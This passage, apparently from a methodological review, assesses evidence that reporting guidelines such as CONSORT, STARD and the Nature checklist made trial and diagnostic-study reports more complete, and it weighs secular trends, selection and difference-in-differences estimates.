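CONSORT for Abstracts, an extension that lists what the abstract of a trial report should contain, offered a better opportunity to measure a guideline's effect. It appeared in January 2008, and some journals acted on it almost at once. *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) analysed 955 abstracts published from 2006 to 2009 in five leading general medical journals. The data covered 25 months before the intervention and 20 after it, leaving out the three months in between, when journals were putting the guideline into practice.

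The journals had taken different approaches:

- *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention the guideline in their instructions to authors.
- *The BMJ* mentioned it but had no policy for implementing it.
- *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* mentioned it and enforced it. Editors emailed authors to ask them to revise the abstract, or assistant editors changed it themselves.

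The main outcome was how many of nine items the abstracts reported. Fewer than half of the abstracts had included each of these items in 2006. Among the nine were allocation concealment, harms and funding. Slides on the study in the EQUATOR Network's *CONSORT for Abstracts* (2011) give the starting figures for two others, 20% for trial design and 0% for sequence generation.

In the two journals that enforced the guideline, the average number of items reported was already rising before the guideline came out, from 1.52 in January 2006 to 2.56 about two years later. It then jumped by 1.50 items (*P* = 0.0037). The monthly rate of increase rose by only 0.0193 items, which could easily be chance (*P* = 0.6). By December 2009 the average was 5.41 items, 53% above the projection from the earlier trend.

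Nineteen months after the intervention began, the estimated effect was 1.50 + 19 × 0.0193, or about 1.9 items. A simple comparison of January 2006 with December 2009 would have given an estimate of 3.9 items, about twice as much, because it would have included the secular trend.

The three journals without enforcement showed no significant change in level or slope. The level change in the enforcing journals was 1.90 items greater than in the others (*P* = 0.0006). The jump is therefore unlikely to have come from something that affected all five journals, such as trial registration. It could still reflect a change specific to *Annals* or *The Lancet*, since the journals chose their own policies and editors who enforce one guideline may be stricter in other ways.

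The relative gain was larger for the five items that fewer than 20% of abstracts had reported in 2006. In the enforcing journals, abstracts reported an average of 2.91 of these items in December 2009, 4.5 times the projected number, and both the level and the slope rose significantly.

The projection is uncertain. The researchers sampled at most 60 abstracts per journal per year, so the monthly averages for the two enforcing journals were based on a mean of ten abstracts or fewer. The model also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The two researchers who scored the abstracts belonged to the CONSORT Group and could recognise each journal by its house style, which might have influenced their scores in doubtful cases.

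Simpler studies of CONSORT for Abstracts can't separate its effect from any earlier trend. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* found that the average score rose from 38.4% before the guideline to 45.4% after it, and that scores improved significantly whether or not the journal endorsed CONSORT. *Abstracts reporting of HIV/AIDS randomized controlled trials* compared 2006–07 with 2014–15 and found that some items, including randomisation and funding, were reported more often, but many others had not improved. If abstracts in these fields were already becoming more complete before 2008, as they were in *Annals* and *The Lancet*, part of the gain would have come without the guideline.

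The evidence from the five journals is stronger, but it concerns editors who asked for specific changes to abstracts of a few hundred words. An assistant editor can find a missing funder in the article and add it to the abstract, but if the article doesn't describe how the investigators concealed the assignments, only the investigators can supply that information.

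## Journals that endorse guidelines compared with those that do not

Comparing journals over the same years is another way to account for the secular trend. If better training is making trial reports more complete everywhere, reports should improve both in journals that endorse CONSORT and in those that don't, so training can't explain a difference between the two groups. CONSORT might explain it, but journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may have published more complete reports anyway.

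### The Cochrane review of CONSORT

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, gathered 50 evaluations of trial reports, covering 16,604 trials. Their Cochrane review updated one from 2006 by Plint and colleagues, which had found only eight evaluations. Most of the 50 scored trials in a single medical field, with a median of 123 trials from six journals. The reviewers often had to find out for themselves which journals endorsed CONSORT and since when.

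They made three comparisons, and some evaluations contributed to more than one:

- trials in endorsing journals with trials in non-endorsing journals (29 evaluations)
- trials in endorsing journals before and after endorsement (11 evaluations)
- trials before and after the publication of CONSORT in 1996 or its revision in 2001, whatever the journal's policy (21 evaluations).

Each comparison covered 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four more specific questions about blinding, and a total score. Partly reported items counted as inadequately reported.

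Endorsing journals did better than non-endorsing journals on 25 of the 27 outcomes. Of these 25 differences, only those in the total score and the first four items in this table were significant at the 1% level.

| Item | Evaluations | Trials | Risk ratio (99% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 16 | 2,396 | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 75% |
| Sample size | 11 | 1,843 | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 76% |
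| Sequence generation | 14 | 2,231 | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 24% |
| Background and rationale | 5 | 513 | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 0% |
| Details of the interventions | 6 | 638 | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 0% |
| Eligibility criteria | 6 | 683 | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 91% |

I² estimates how much of the variation between the evaluations' results comes from real differences between them rather than chance. At an I² of 75%, results for allocation concealment differed a good deal, so the average of 1.81 may not fit any particular field. Results for sequence generation were much more consistent. The result for background and rationale depended on which evaluations were included. When the reviewers left out those that didn't strictly meet their definition of endorsement, the ratio fell to 1.05 and was no longer significant.

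The gain that a ratio implies depends on how many trials would report the item anyway. In non-endorsing journals, 22% of trials adequately reported allocation concealment. Multiplying 22% by 1.81 gives about 40%, a gain of 18 percentage points, but 60% of trials would still lack an adequate description. The confidence interval implies a gain of between about 5 and 35 points. In a field where only 10% of trials report concealment, the same ratio would mean a gain of 8 points.

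The observed share in endorsing journals was 45%, somewhat above the 40% obtained by multiplying the 22% in other journals by the ratio of 1.81. Both observed shares pool the trials from all 16 evaluations, so the two groups may contain different mixes of medical fields. The ratio avoids this problem because the reviewers compared journals within each evaluation before averaging the results.

Seven outcomes improved significantly in endorsing journals after endorsement, though three of these results came from one evaluation each. The share of trials that adequately reported how many participants each analysis included rose from 38% to 76%. The share that adequately reported harms was 1.39 times as high after endorsement as before. For sequence generation the ratio was 1.46, but the confidence interval (0.99 to 2.16) just included 1. Because these are before-and-after comparisons, the general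 trend toward better reporting could account for some or all of the improvement.

One result showed worse reporting after endorsement. In a single evaluation of 75 trials, reporting of one aspect of blinding fell to about a quarter of its earlier level (ratio 0.26, 0.09 to 0.73). A shorter version of the review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), states that no evidence suggests endorsement hinders reporting. That claim is slightly too strong, but one small evaluation is little reason to think endorsement does harm.

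In the comparison of reporting before and after CONSORT's publication, the largest significant ratio was 2.45, for sample size. It fell to 1.80 when the reviewers removed two evaluations with unusually large effects.

The journal version also discloses that three of its authors, Altman, Moher and Schulz, had led CONSORT since it began, so they had a stake in the answer. But some of the review's choices worked against CONSORT. When the reviewers couldn't find out when a journal had endorsed CONSORT, they sometimes counted all its trials as coming from an endorsing journal, which would tend to shrink any difference.

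### What the difference between journals can mean

None of the 50 evaluations was an experiment, and only four of the 53 publications describing them reported any adjustment for other differences between the groups. Turner and colleagues responded by using 99% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%. A wider interval allows for more random error but is still centred on the same estimate, so it doesn't correct for differences between the journals.

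The most obvious difference is in editorial resources. A journal with a statistician on its staff and many submissions to choose from may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to publish complete reports, whether or not it endorses CONSORT. Well-funded research teams may also send their trials to journals that happen to endorse CONSORT. In one evaluation of obstetric trials, the only characteristic that predicted better reporting was having more than one trial centre.

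In the Cochrane ratings discussed earlier, journals with high impact factors and journals with none differed by 35 points on allocation concealment, more than the 23 points between endorsing and non-endorsing journals. But Kilicoglu and colleagues found only a weak correlation with impact factor, so selection could explain much or little of the difference between endorsing and non-endorsing journals.

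The number of journals also limits what an evaluation can establish. If it compares three endorsing journals with three others, one unusually careful editor can create a difference between the groups, and scoring more articles from the same six journals won't remove that difference. Similarly, the later evaluations mostly share the weaknesses of the earlier ones, so the close match between the updated review's ratio for allocation concealment and the 1.66 that Plint and colleagues found is only limited reassurance.

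Turner and colleagues also counted any form of support as endorsement, from a single editorial to a required checklist. Few journals have strict policies. In *Family medicine journals’ endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration*, six of the 43 journals required authors to follow CONSORT.

The reviewers could not separate journals that enforced CONSORT from those that only mentioned it. Editors gave vague answers even when the reviewers contacted them directly, and most journals had no standard procedure. Averaging over both kinds of journal can hide a strong effect. Suppose one endorsing journal in five enforces CONSORT, which raises reporting of an item by 20 percentage points, and endorsement has no effect in the other four. If the journals publish equal numbers of trials, the average effect is only 4 points. An editor considering whether to check every manuscript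 would learn little from that average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement has been a weak intervention so far.

CONSORT also influenced reports in journals that did not endorse it. An author may first encounter the checklist when submitting to an endorsing journal, be rejected, and send the revised manuscript to a journal that has never mentioned CONSORT. Others learn the guideline from a course or a co-author. If CONSORT improves reports in both groups of journals, comparing the groups will understate its total effect.

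Weak enforcement and exposure to CONSORT elsewhere make the difference between journals smaller than the effect of a fully applied guideline, so Turner and colleagues believe they underestimated CONSORT's effect. But selection probably makes the difference larger, and the evaluations don't show which bias is greater. The reviewers recommended a randomised trial that would ask only some non-endorsing journals to endorse CONSORT.

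### Too few studies of other guidelines

Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues (2014), in *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals’ endorsement*, looked for similar evidence on guidelines other than CONSORT. They identified 101 guidelines whose developers had described their methods and reached a consensus. They found no evaluation relating completeness to endorsement for 92 of these. They found 26 evaluations of the other nine, but could analyse data from only 13, which covered seven guidelines, including STARD, PRISMA and STROBE.

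The results were inconclusive. Most items in the comparison of endorsing with non-endorsing journals came from a single evaluation. The median number of articles was 85 in that comparison and 20 in the comparison before and after endorsement. Almost no differences were statistically significant, although systematic reviews in journals that endorsed PRISMA had significantly higher total scores than those in other journals.

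Samples this small can easily miss a large effect. If 4 of 10 articles reported an item before endorsement and 7 of 10 did afterwards, the ratio would be 1.75, nearly as large as the one for allocation concealment in the CONSORT review. But its 99% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 5.4, so the data would be compatible with a substantial decline or a fivefold improvement. Stevens and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that endorsement doesn't work.

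Another weakness of the before-and-after comparisons is that, in 7 of the 10 relevant evaluations, some of the "before" articles were published before the guideline existed. This left more time for reporting to improve for other reasons.

Evidence is scarce partly because few developers formally evaluate whether their guidelines improve reports. The review's protocol, *Does journal endorsement of reporting guidelines influence the completeness of reporting* (Shamseer, Stevens and colleagues, 2012), cites a survey in which the developers of only 5 of 30 guidelines had done so. The protocol also excluded interrupted time series, which can account for a trend that began before endorsement.

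### Subtracting one change from another

A difference-in-differences study deals with the secular trend and with fixed differences between journals at the same time. Researchers measure reporting in two groups of journals before and after one group adopts a policy. They then subtract the change in the other group from the change in the adopting group:

effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

*A* is the share of articles that report an item in the adopting journals and *C* is the share in the comparison journals. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the policy. Here are some invented figures for allocation concealment:

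| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals that endorse CONSORT | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Journals that never endorse it | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Difference between the groups | 15 points | 25 points | **10 points** |

Comparing endorsing and non-endorsing journals only in the later period would give an effect of 25 points, but 15 of those points existed before any journal endorsed CONSORT. Comparing endorsing journals only with their own earlier results would give 20 points, including any change that would have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts the earlier 15-point gap from the later 25-point gap, which gives an effect of 10 points.

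This estimate assumes that, without endorsement, both groups would have gained the same number of points. If the endorsing journals were already improving faster, perhaps because they had hired more editors, the estimate is too high. Researchers can check for this if they have several measurements from before the policy, but not if they have only one.

The assumption also depends on whether one measures change in percentage points or as a ratio. In the invented example, reporting rose by a factor of 1.67 in both groups (50/30 and 25/15). If the secular trend multiplies reporting by a common factor instead of adding a common number of points, these figures imply that endorsement had no effect.

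If authors in non-endorsing journals learned about CONSORT elsewhere, the estimate is biased in the other direction. Suppose this exposure accounts for 4 of the 10 points those journals gained. Without CONSORT, they would have gained 6 points, so CONSORT's effect in the endorsing journals was 14 points, not 10.

Some evaluations in the CONSORT review contained the figures needed for this calculation, but Turner and colleagues judged them too sparse to combine. The review also describes a 2001 study by Moher, Jones and Lepage, which compared three journals that adopted CONSORT (*The BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*) with one that had not, the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the adopting journals, the share of trials with unclear reporting of allocation concealment fell from 61% to 39%, a drop of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 38 points). The share also fell in the *New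 England Journal of Medicine*, so CONSORT may not account for all of the improvement in the adopting journals. Because the study had only one comparison journal, anything unusual about that journal could distort the result.

### The Nature journals' checklist

A policy stricter than endorsement gives a better test of whether guidelines improve reporting. Many journals had endorsed guidelines for reporting animal research, but Cramond, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *Protocol for a retrospective, controlled cohort study*, noted evidence that endorsement had not improved published reports much. In May 2013 the Nature journals began to require a checklist for life-sciences articles. During revision, authors had to state whether they had taken certain measures against bias and where the manuscript described them.

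The Edinburgh-based study that followed this protocol, *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019), compared articles submitted to the Nature journals before and after the policy change. A researcher matched each article with one from another publisher on a similar topic and, where possible, from about the same date. The researcher then removed the authors' names, dates and journal details to make it harder for assessors to tell which group an article belonged to. Two trained assessors scored each article, and a third settled disagreements.

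For the main outcome, an article on experiments in live animals had to report whether the investigators had assigned animals to groups at random, whether they had worked blinded, how they had chosen the sample size, and whether they had excluded any animals from the analysis. An article could meet the first three requirements by stating that the investigators had *not* taken the measure. The last column of the table is the change in the Nature journals minus the change in the matched articles.

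| Matter reported | Nature journals before | Nature journals after | Matched articles before | Matched articles after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% | 52 points |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% | 54 points |
| Sample size | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% | 59 points |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% | 15 points |
| All four, where relevant | 0% | 16% | 1% | 1% | 16 points |

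The gap between the Nature journals and the others barely existed before the policy, unlike the gap between endorsing and non-endorsing journals in the CONSORT review. A general improvement in reporting over time can't explain it, unless something was improving reports in the Nature journals and hardly anywhere else. The gains for randomisation, blinding and sample size are several times the 18 points estimated for allocation concealment in journals that endorsed CONSORT. These figures cover different kinds of research and different items, but the contrast is consistent with a required checklist improving reporting more than a recommended one.

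Even so, only 31% of articles reported whether any animals had been excluded, so at most 31% could have met all four requirements. The researchers had originally defined success as 80% of articles meeting all four. Before looking at the data, they made the size of the change their main outcome instead, because the 80% target would have missed any improvement that fell short of it. They didn't have the checklists that authors had submitted, so they couldn't tell whether editors had accepted incomplete checklists or had judged the articles more generously than the assessors did.

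The policy had less effect on articles about experiments with cells or tissue outside a living animal. The share that met all four requirements rose from 0% to 3%, which was not a significant change. Reporting of the animals' species and strain did not change significantly either, but nearly all articles already gave this information.

The matched articles, 47 of them from *PLoS One*, came from 198 journals, few of which resemble *Nature* in prestige or editorial staffing. The study therefore can't show how similar journals would have changed without the checklist. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, compared *Nature* with a closer match, *Cell*, which recommended reporting much the same information but didn't require a checklist. They used 20 articles on animal experiments from each journal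 in early 2013 and another 20 from each in early 2015. Reporting on randomisation rose from 15% to 85% in *Nature* and fell from 5% to 0% in *Cell*, a difference-in-differences of 75 points. For blinding, the difference-in-differences was 40 points, because reporting in *Cell* also improved, from 5% to 30%.

These samples are small, but a gap of 75 points is too wide to be due to chance. The higher percentages for *Nature* may partly reflect more lenient scoring. Han and colleagues gave credit for information in a cited article, while the Edinburgh assessors required every animal experiment in an article to comply.

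*Nature* also improved on an automated measure. In *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, the journal's average score rose by nearly two points over a few years around the introduction of the checklist, mostly because more authors addressed blinding, randomisation and the sex of the subjects. The score for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published several reports calling for greater rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. This comparison is looser than the one with *Cell* because those years begin after *Nature* changed its policy.

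None of these studies can separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the attention that came with it. Editors and peer reviewers at the Nature journals may have started asking more questions about bias at the same time. This matters little to a journal considering the whole policy, but a journal that copied only the checklist might get a smaller improvement.

Much of the new information was that studies had lacked a safeguard. After the change, 23% of the animal studies in the Nature journals reported that the investigators had worked blinded, up from 4%. Another 40% met the reporting requirement for blinding in other ways, mostly by stating that the investigators had not worked blinded. For sample size, 15% described a calculation made in advance, and 49% mentioned the subject but had not made one. Readers could at least take the missing safeguards into account, which they couldn't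 do when authors left the subject out.

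## Repeated surveys of diagnostic accuracy studies under STARD

In three surveys, researchers scored studies of diagnostic tests from the same 12 journals on the same checklist. The first survey covers articles from 2000, before STARD appeared in 2003, and the other two cover articles from 2004 and 2012. The average score rose each time, but it is much less clear how much STARD contributed. Later comparisons within two radiology journals leave similar doubt about the effect of making the checklist mandatory.

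### The same 12 journals in 2000, 2004 and 2012

Six of the journals, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, cover general medicine, and six, including *Radiology* and *Clinical Chemistry*, cover particular fields. All had impact factors of at least 4. Assessors scored articles against the original 25-item checklist. Six of the items concern both the index test and the reference standard, and an article that covered only one of the two earned half a point for that item.

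*Quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2005) reports a baseline average of 11.9 STARD items per article in 124 articles from 2000. Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *The quality of diagnostic accuracy studies since the STARD statement*, found an average of 13.6 in 141 articles from 2004. Korevaar (2016), in *Increasing value in diagnostic research*, reports an average of 15.3 in 112 articles from 2012. After adjustment for differences between journals, the average rose by 1.8 items from 2000 to 2004 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.0) and by 1.7 items from 2004 to 2012 (0.9 to 2.5).

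| What the article reports | 2000 | 2004 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria, setting and location | 28% | 21% | 65% |
| Whether participants formed a consecutive series, or how else the investigators chose them | 57% | 77% | 55% |
| Blinding of the people reading the index test | 37% | 40% | 58% |
| Blinding of the people reading the reference standard | 19% | 28% | 37% |
| Severity of disease, and other diagnoses in people without it | 23% | 53% | 85% |
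| Accuracy with confidence intervals | 32% | 40% | 66% |
| Adverse events from the tests | 17% | 11% | 11% |
| Flow diagram (recommended, but not scored) | 2% | 12% | 36% |

In 2012, almost two thirds of articles still lacked a flow diagram, which shows how many people entered the study, how many had each test and where the others dropped out. Reporting of how participants were chosen became more common and then fell back to its starting level. This information matters because investigators who choose their own patients can select easy cases.

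Korevaar concludes from the spread of scores that the least complete quarter of articles had barely improved since 2004. But the share of articles reporting no more than half of the items fell from 38% to 26%, so some of the improvement reached the weaker reports. The share reporting more than 20 items rose from 2% to 10%.

Study design made a larger difference than the year of publication. In 2012, articles reported an average of 16.8 items if the investigators had recruited everyone under a single set of criteria, such as all patients suspected of having a disease, and 12.1 if they had recruited people with and without the disease separately. Studies that recruit separately are the most likely to exaggerate a test's accuracy, so their readers most need the missing information. The mix of designs hardly changed between surveys, so it can't explain the rise in scores.

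STARD might explain the rise in scores, but the surveys include only one year from before the guideline, so we can't project the earlier trend forward. The timing isn't good evidence for STARD either. Scores rose by about 0.45 items a year between 2000 and 2004, and STARD did not exist for most of that period. They rose by about 0.2 items a year between 2004 and 2012, while the number of these journals endorsing STARD went from 7 to 11. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the pace may not have changed, but a long-term trend unrelated to STARD would also produce a steady pace.

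Smidt and colleagues found no greater improvement in journals that had adopted STARD by 2004 than in those that had not. This test was early, and many articles published that year must have been under way before the guideline came out. A later test was impossible in these journals because by 2012 only the *New England Journal of Medicine* had not endorsed STARD, and it contributed three articles. Of the 112 articles from 2012, seven mentioned STARD.

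Different people scored the 2012 articles. They used the same form and trained with an assessor from the earlier surveys, but they knew each article's journal. They could also have scored slightly more generously than the earlier assessors, which would matter because the gain was only 1.7 items.

### A pooled estimate from the early years

Korevaar, van Enst and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting quality of diagnostic accuracy studies*, gathered 16 evaluations covering 1,496 articles. Six of the evaluations gave separate results for articles from before and after STARD. Across these six, the later articles reported an average of 1.41 more of the 25 STARD items (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 2.18), a gain of a little under 6 percentage points.

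The six evaluations include the 2000–2004 comparison, so this result does not independently confirm the surveys of the 12 journals. It also mainly covers the period soon after STARD, since 349 of the 383 post-STARD articles in the fuller account in Korevaar's thesis date from 2004 or 2005. The evaluations' results varied considerably (I² was 66%), partly because assessors scored items differently. For the item on the study population, some accepted the eligibility criteria alone, while others also required the setting and location.

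The estimate may be somewhat too high. Six other evaluations measured change over time in ways that the reviewers couldn't pool. One showed an upward trend, but four showed no improvement, including one with a slight decline.

Reporting improved less than the developers of STARD had hoped. Eight major journals published the guideline simultaneously in 2003, and over 200 later endorsed it. Korevaar and Cohen (2015), in *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, write that they had expected major improvements to follow automatically from this support. They concluded that developers can't rely on journals alone and must find other ways to reach authors and reviewers.

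### Why scores on the two checklists cannot be joined

Most newer surveys can't be added to the series of 11.9, 13.6 and 15.3 because they use the 2015 revision of STARD. Bossuyt and colleagues kept some items, reworded, combined or split others, and added new ones, which brought the total to 30. Because the items differ, converting to percentages doesn't make scores from the two versions comparable.

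Many of the new items were easy to satisfy, including a structured abstract, the clinical background, the implications for practice and the sources of funding. All 39 accuracy studies that *Radiology* published in 2015 already reported these four, although the revised list came out only in October of that year. The revision also dropped two items on the reproducibility of test results, which articles had often omitted. A typical article could therefore gain several points without any change to its text. Other additions, such as the sample size calculation and the registration number, lowered scores because hardly any studies reported them.

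Rewording an item had a similar effect. The first item on both lists is for authors to identify the article as a study of diagnostic accuracy. In the 2012 survey, assessors gave credit only if the title or abstract contained the words "diagnostic accuracy", and 30% of articles passed. Under the 2015 version, any measure of accuracy, such as sensitivity, is enough, and every article in the *Radiology* sample passed.

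An item that barely changed can still get very different results when a new team scores it. Both versions of STARD ask for a cross-tabulation, which shows how many people with and without the disease tested positive and negative. In the 2012 survey, 92 of 112 articles had one. *Radiology* supplied 30 of the 112, so at least a third of its articles passed, even if all 20 failures were in that journal. Another team found a cross-tabulation in only 5% of *Radiology*'s articles from 2015. The new assessors probably wanted something more specific, since the journal's authors are unlikely to have abandoned the practice within three years.

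Researchers could solve this by scoring old and new articles together on one checklist. The two comparisons of radiology journals used this method over a four-year span.

### *Radiology* requires the checklist, *European Radiology* recommends it

*Radiology* had endorsed STARD since 2003, and in February 2016 it began requiring authors to submit the checklist for their type of study with all original research. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, compared 39 accuracy studies that the journal published in 2015 with 27 from 2019. They assessed 29 items, leaving out the one on why the investigators chose their reference standard. That item applies only if alternatives exist, and an assessor can't tell whether a paper omits the reason because there were none.

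The median rose from 18.0 items to 19.5. The average rose more, by 2.2 items (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.3), because the lower scores improved most. A quarter of the 2015 articles scored 15.5 or less, compared with 18.5 or less in 2019. This differs from the uneven progress in the 12 journals. One would hope for this result from a requirement, because it also reaches authors who would ignore a recommendation.

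The same team had already studied *European Radiology*, which began to encourage but not require STARD in mid-2017. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*, scored 42 studies from 2015 and 72 from 2019 on the same 29 items. The average score rose from 15.1 to 16.3.

| What the article reports | *Radiology* 2015 | *Radiology* 2019 | *European Radiology* 2015 | *European Radiology* 2019 |
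|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| Whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | 56% | 93% | 45% | 54% |
| Participants' baseline characteristics | 62% | 93% | 55% | 61% |
| Objectives and hypotheses | 31% | 59% | 14% | 15% |
| Methods for estimating accuracy | 67% | 59% | 29% | 60% |
| Sample size and how the investigators determined it | 5% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
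| Handling of missing data | 31% | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% | 17% | 6% |

In *Radiology*, the first three rows account for more than half of the gain in the average score. Almost all the later articles included a flow diagram, but reporting of missing data and indeterminate results did not improve. These items matter because a test can look more accurate if the investigators leave out patients whose results were unclear. Reporting of missing data fell from 12 of 39 articles to 6 of 27, and reporting of sample size calculations rose from 2 articles to 3, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

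Stahl and colleagues conclude that making the checklist mandatory significantly increased adherence. Their data establish the increase, but the study of *Radiology* has no comparison journal and only one year on each side of the policy, so it can't separate the requirement's effect from a trend already under way. Flow diagrams, for example, had been getting more common since 2000 in the 12 journals, including *Radiology*. The revised checklist also came out between the two years and changed the flow diagram from a recommendation to a numbered item, which might have persuaded some authors to include one without any action by the journal.

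*European Radiology* can serve as a rough control, since the same team scored both journals for the same years. *Radiology* gained 2.2 items and *European Radiology* gained 1.2, so the estimated effect of *Radiology*'s stricter policy is 1.0 item. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 2.4, so the true difference could be zero. The difference is clearer for flow diagrams, where *Radiology* gained 29 percentage points more (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 53), although this is the most striking of about thirty items one could have picked.

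Even a precise difference would be hard to interpret. *European Radiology* also had a policy, so the comparison is between a requirement and a recommendation, and the requirement had been in place for over a year longer. The journals' initial scores also differed by about three items. *Radiology*'s editors may have made other changes in 2016, or authors with incomplete records may have started submitting their studies elsewhere. The assessors knew each article's journal and year, and what the policy was meant to achieve.

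The result fits the pattern in the Nature journals, where a required checklist was associated with large gains on some items and small gains on others. But the gain in *Radiology* was small enough that a background trend could explain a fair part of it.

### Surveys of particular fields

Most surveys using the 2015 checklist cover one medical field at one point in time. The average share of items reported ranges from about a third to the 74% that Stahl and colleagues cite for the *Korean Journal of Radiology*, but much of this variation comes from differences in how the surveys score items.

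The lowest average comes from *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* (Nassar, Levis and colleagues, 2022), which examined 106 studies from 2018–2021 of questionnaires that doctors use to find undiagnosed depression. The average study adequately reported 11.5 of 34 items, or 34%, with two-part items counted as two. The bedside ultrasound studies that Prager and colleagues scored averaged 66%, but they received credit for partly reported and inapplicable items. The average depression study partly reported another 8.6 items, and about 3.8 did not apply to it. If each partly reported item earned half a point and each inapplicable one a full point, the depression studies would average about 58%, and most of the gap would disappear.

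The remaining omissions in the depression studies are serious. Only 7% adequately reported accuracy together with its precision, although the median study included 37 people with depression, few enough to leave the questionnaire's sensitivity uncertain. Only 25% adequately explained the cut-off score above which a person screened positive. If investigators try several cut-offs and publish the one that performed best, the questionnaire will probably do worse in new patients.

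In laboratory medicine, *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD)* examined 45 articles on biomarkers from four journals in 2019. The articles reported about 18 STARD items on average, with a range of 7 to 33. Three of the four journals mentioned STARD in their instructions, yet only six articles came with a completed checklist. Several experts who commented on the survey thought that blinding was meaningless when a machine measures the biomarker. Patrick Bossuyt, who led the development of STARD, replied that whether blinding matters depends on how much human judgement goes into handling the sample and interpreting the result. If the critics are right, some low scores in this field reflect a poor fit between the checklist and the studies.

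The original checklist also remained in use. *Quality Assessment of Research Articles in Nuclear Medicine Using STARD and QUADAS-2* reports an average of about 17 of 25 items for 101 articles in five journals, compared with 15.3 in the 12 prominent journals in 2012. Nuclear medicine articles may be more complete, since imaging studies also scored highest in the 2012 survey, or the assessors may have been more lenient.

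Comparisons within a survey avoid this problem because the same people scored both groups. Prager and colleagues found that studies reported an average of 20.5 items in journals that had adopted STARD and 18.6 in other journals. Stahl and colleagues summarise three further surveys, of magnetic resonance imaging, pathology and CT angiography, in which the difference was 1.1 to 1.3 items. Reporting was more complete in the adopting journals in all four surveys, but journals chose whether to adopt STARD, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the comparisons between journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT.

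### Abstracts and studies of AI tests

Many readers see only the abstract, but Korevaar reports that 103 abstracts from the 12 journals in 2012 contained an average of 10.1 of 21 important pieces of information. Fewer than half gave the setting, the method of choosing patients or confidence intervals. An extension called STARD for Abstracts followed in 2017.

Thompson, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *It was not easy to identify the study design from the title*, compared abstracts from before and after that extension. They randomly sampled 320 articles that Embase, a large medical database, had indexed as diagnostic accuracy studies in 2012 and 2019. A short label for the study's design appeared in 11% of abstracts from 2012 and 15% from 2019. If the sample was split about evenly between the years, this 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. A label is also only a small part of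 what an abstract should contain, so we can infer little about the rest from this comparison.

Abstracts on AI tests have had similar gaps. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* scored 51 abstracts. All of them stated the study's objectives, but only 8 gave an estimate of accuracy with its statistical uncertainty, 9 gave the eligibility criteria and setting, and none gave a registration number. *Artificial intelligence abstracts from the European Congress of Radiology* found that 184 conference abstracts reported an average of 5.4 of 10 items. Only 17 described who was eligible and where the data came from, so readers of the other 167 could not tell whether the patients resembled those in any particular clinic.

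Both surveys examined abstracts from before STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for studies in which the index test uses AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it covers matters that the general checklist doesn't, such as where the dataset came from, how it was labelled, whether the system was tested on outside data, and whether it is fair to different groups of patients. The additions make the checklist longer, which *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* identifies as a possible barrier to its use. They also mean that STARD-AI scores will not be comparable with scores on the 2015 checklist.

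Some authors already declare that they have followed STARD-AI. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer*, for example, states that the study adheres to the guideline's "core principles". Such a statement shows that the authors know the guideline. Independent assessors would have to score AI studies from before and after 2025 on the same items to find out whether STARD-AI makes articles more complete, preferably in journals that require the checklist and in similar journals that do not.

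## Surveys of systematic reviews before and after PRISMA and its 2020 revision

Systematic reviews have had a reporting guideline since 1999, when an international group published QUOROM, a checklist for meta-analyses of randomised trials. PRISMA replaced it in 2009. Reviews have become more complete since the 1980s, when Cynthia Mulrow found that only one of 50 medical reviews clearly described its methods for finding, selecting and appraising studies. PRISMA's contribution to this improvement is much less clear. The 2020 revision changed the checklist so much that, as with STARD, older and newer scores can't be compared directly.

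### Reporting under the 2009 checklist

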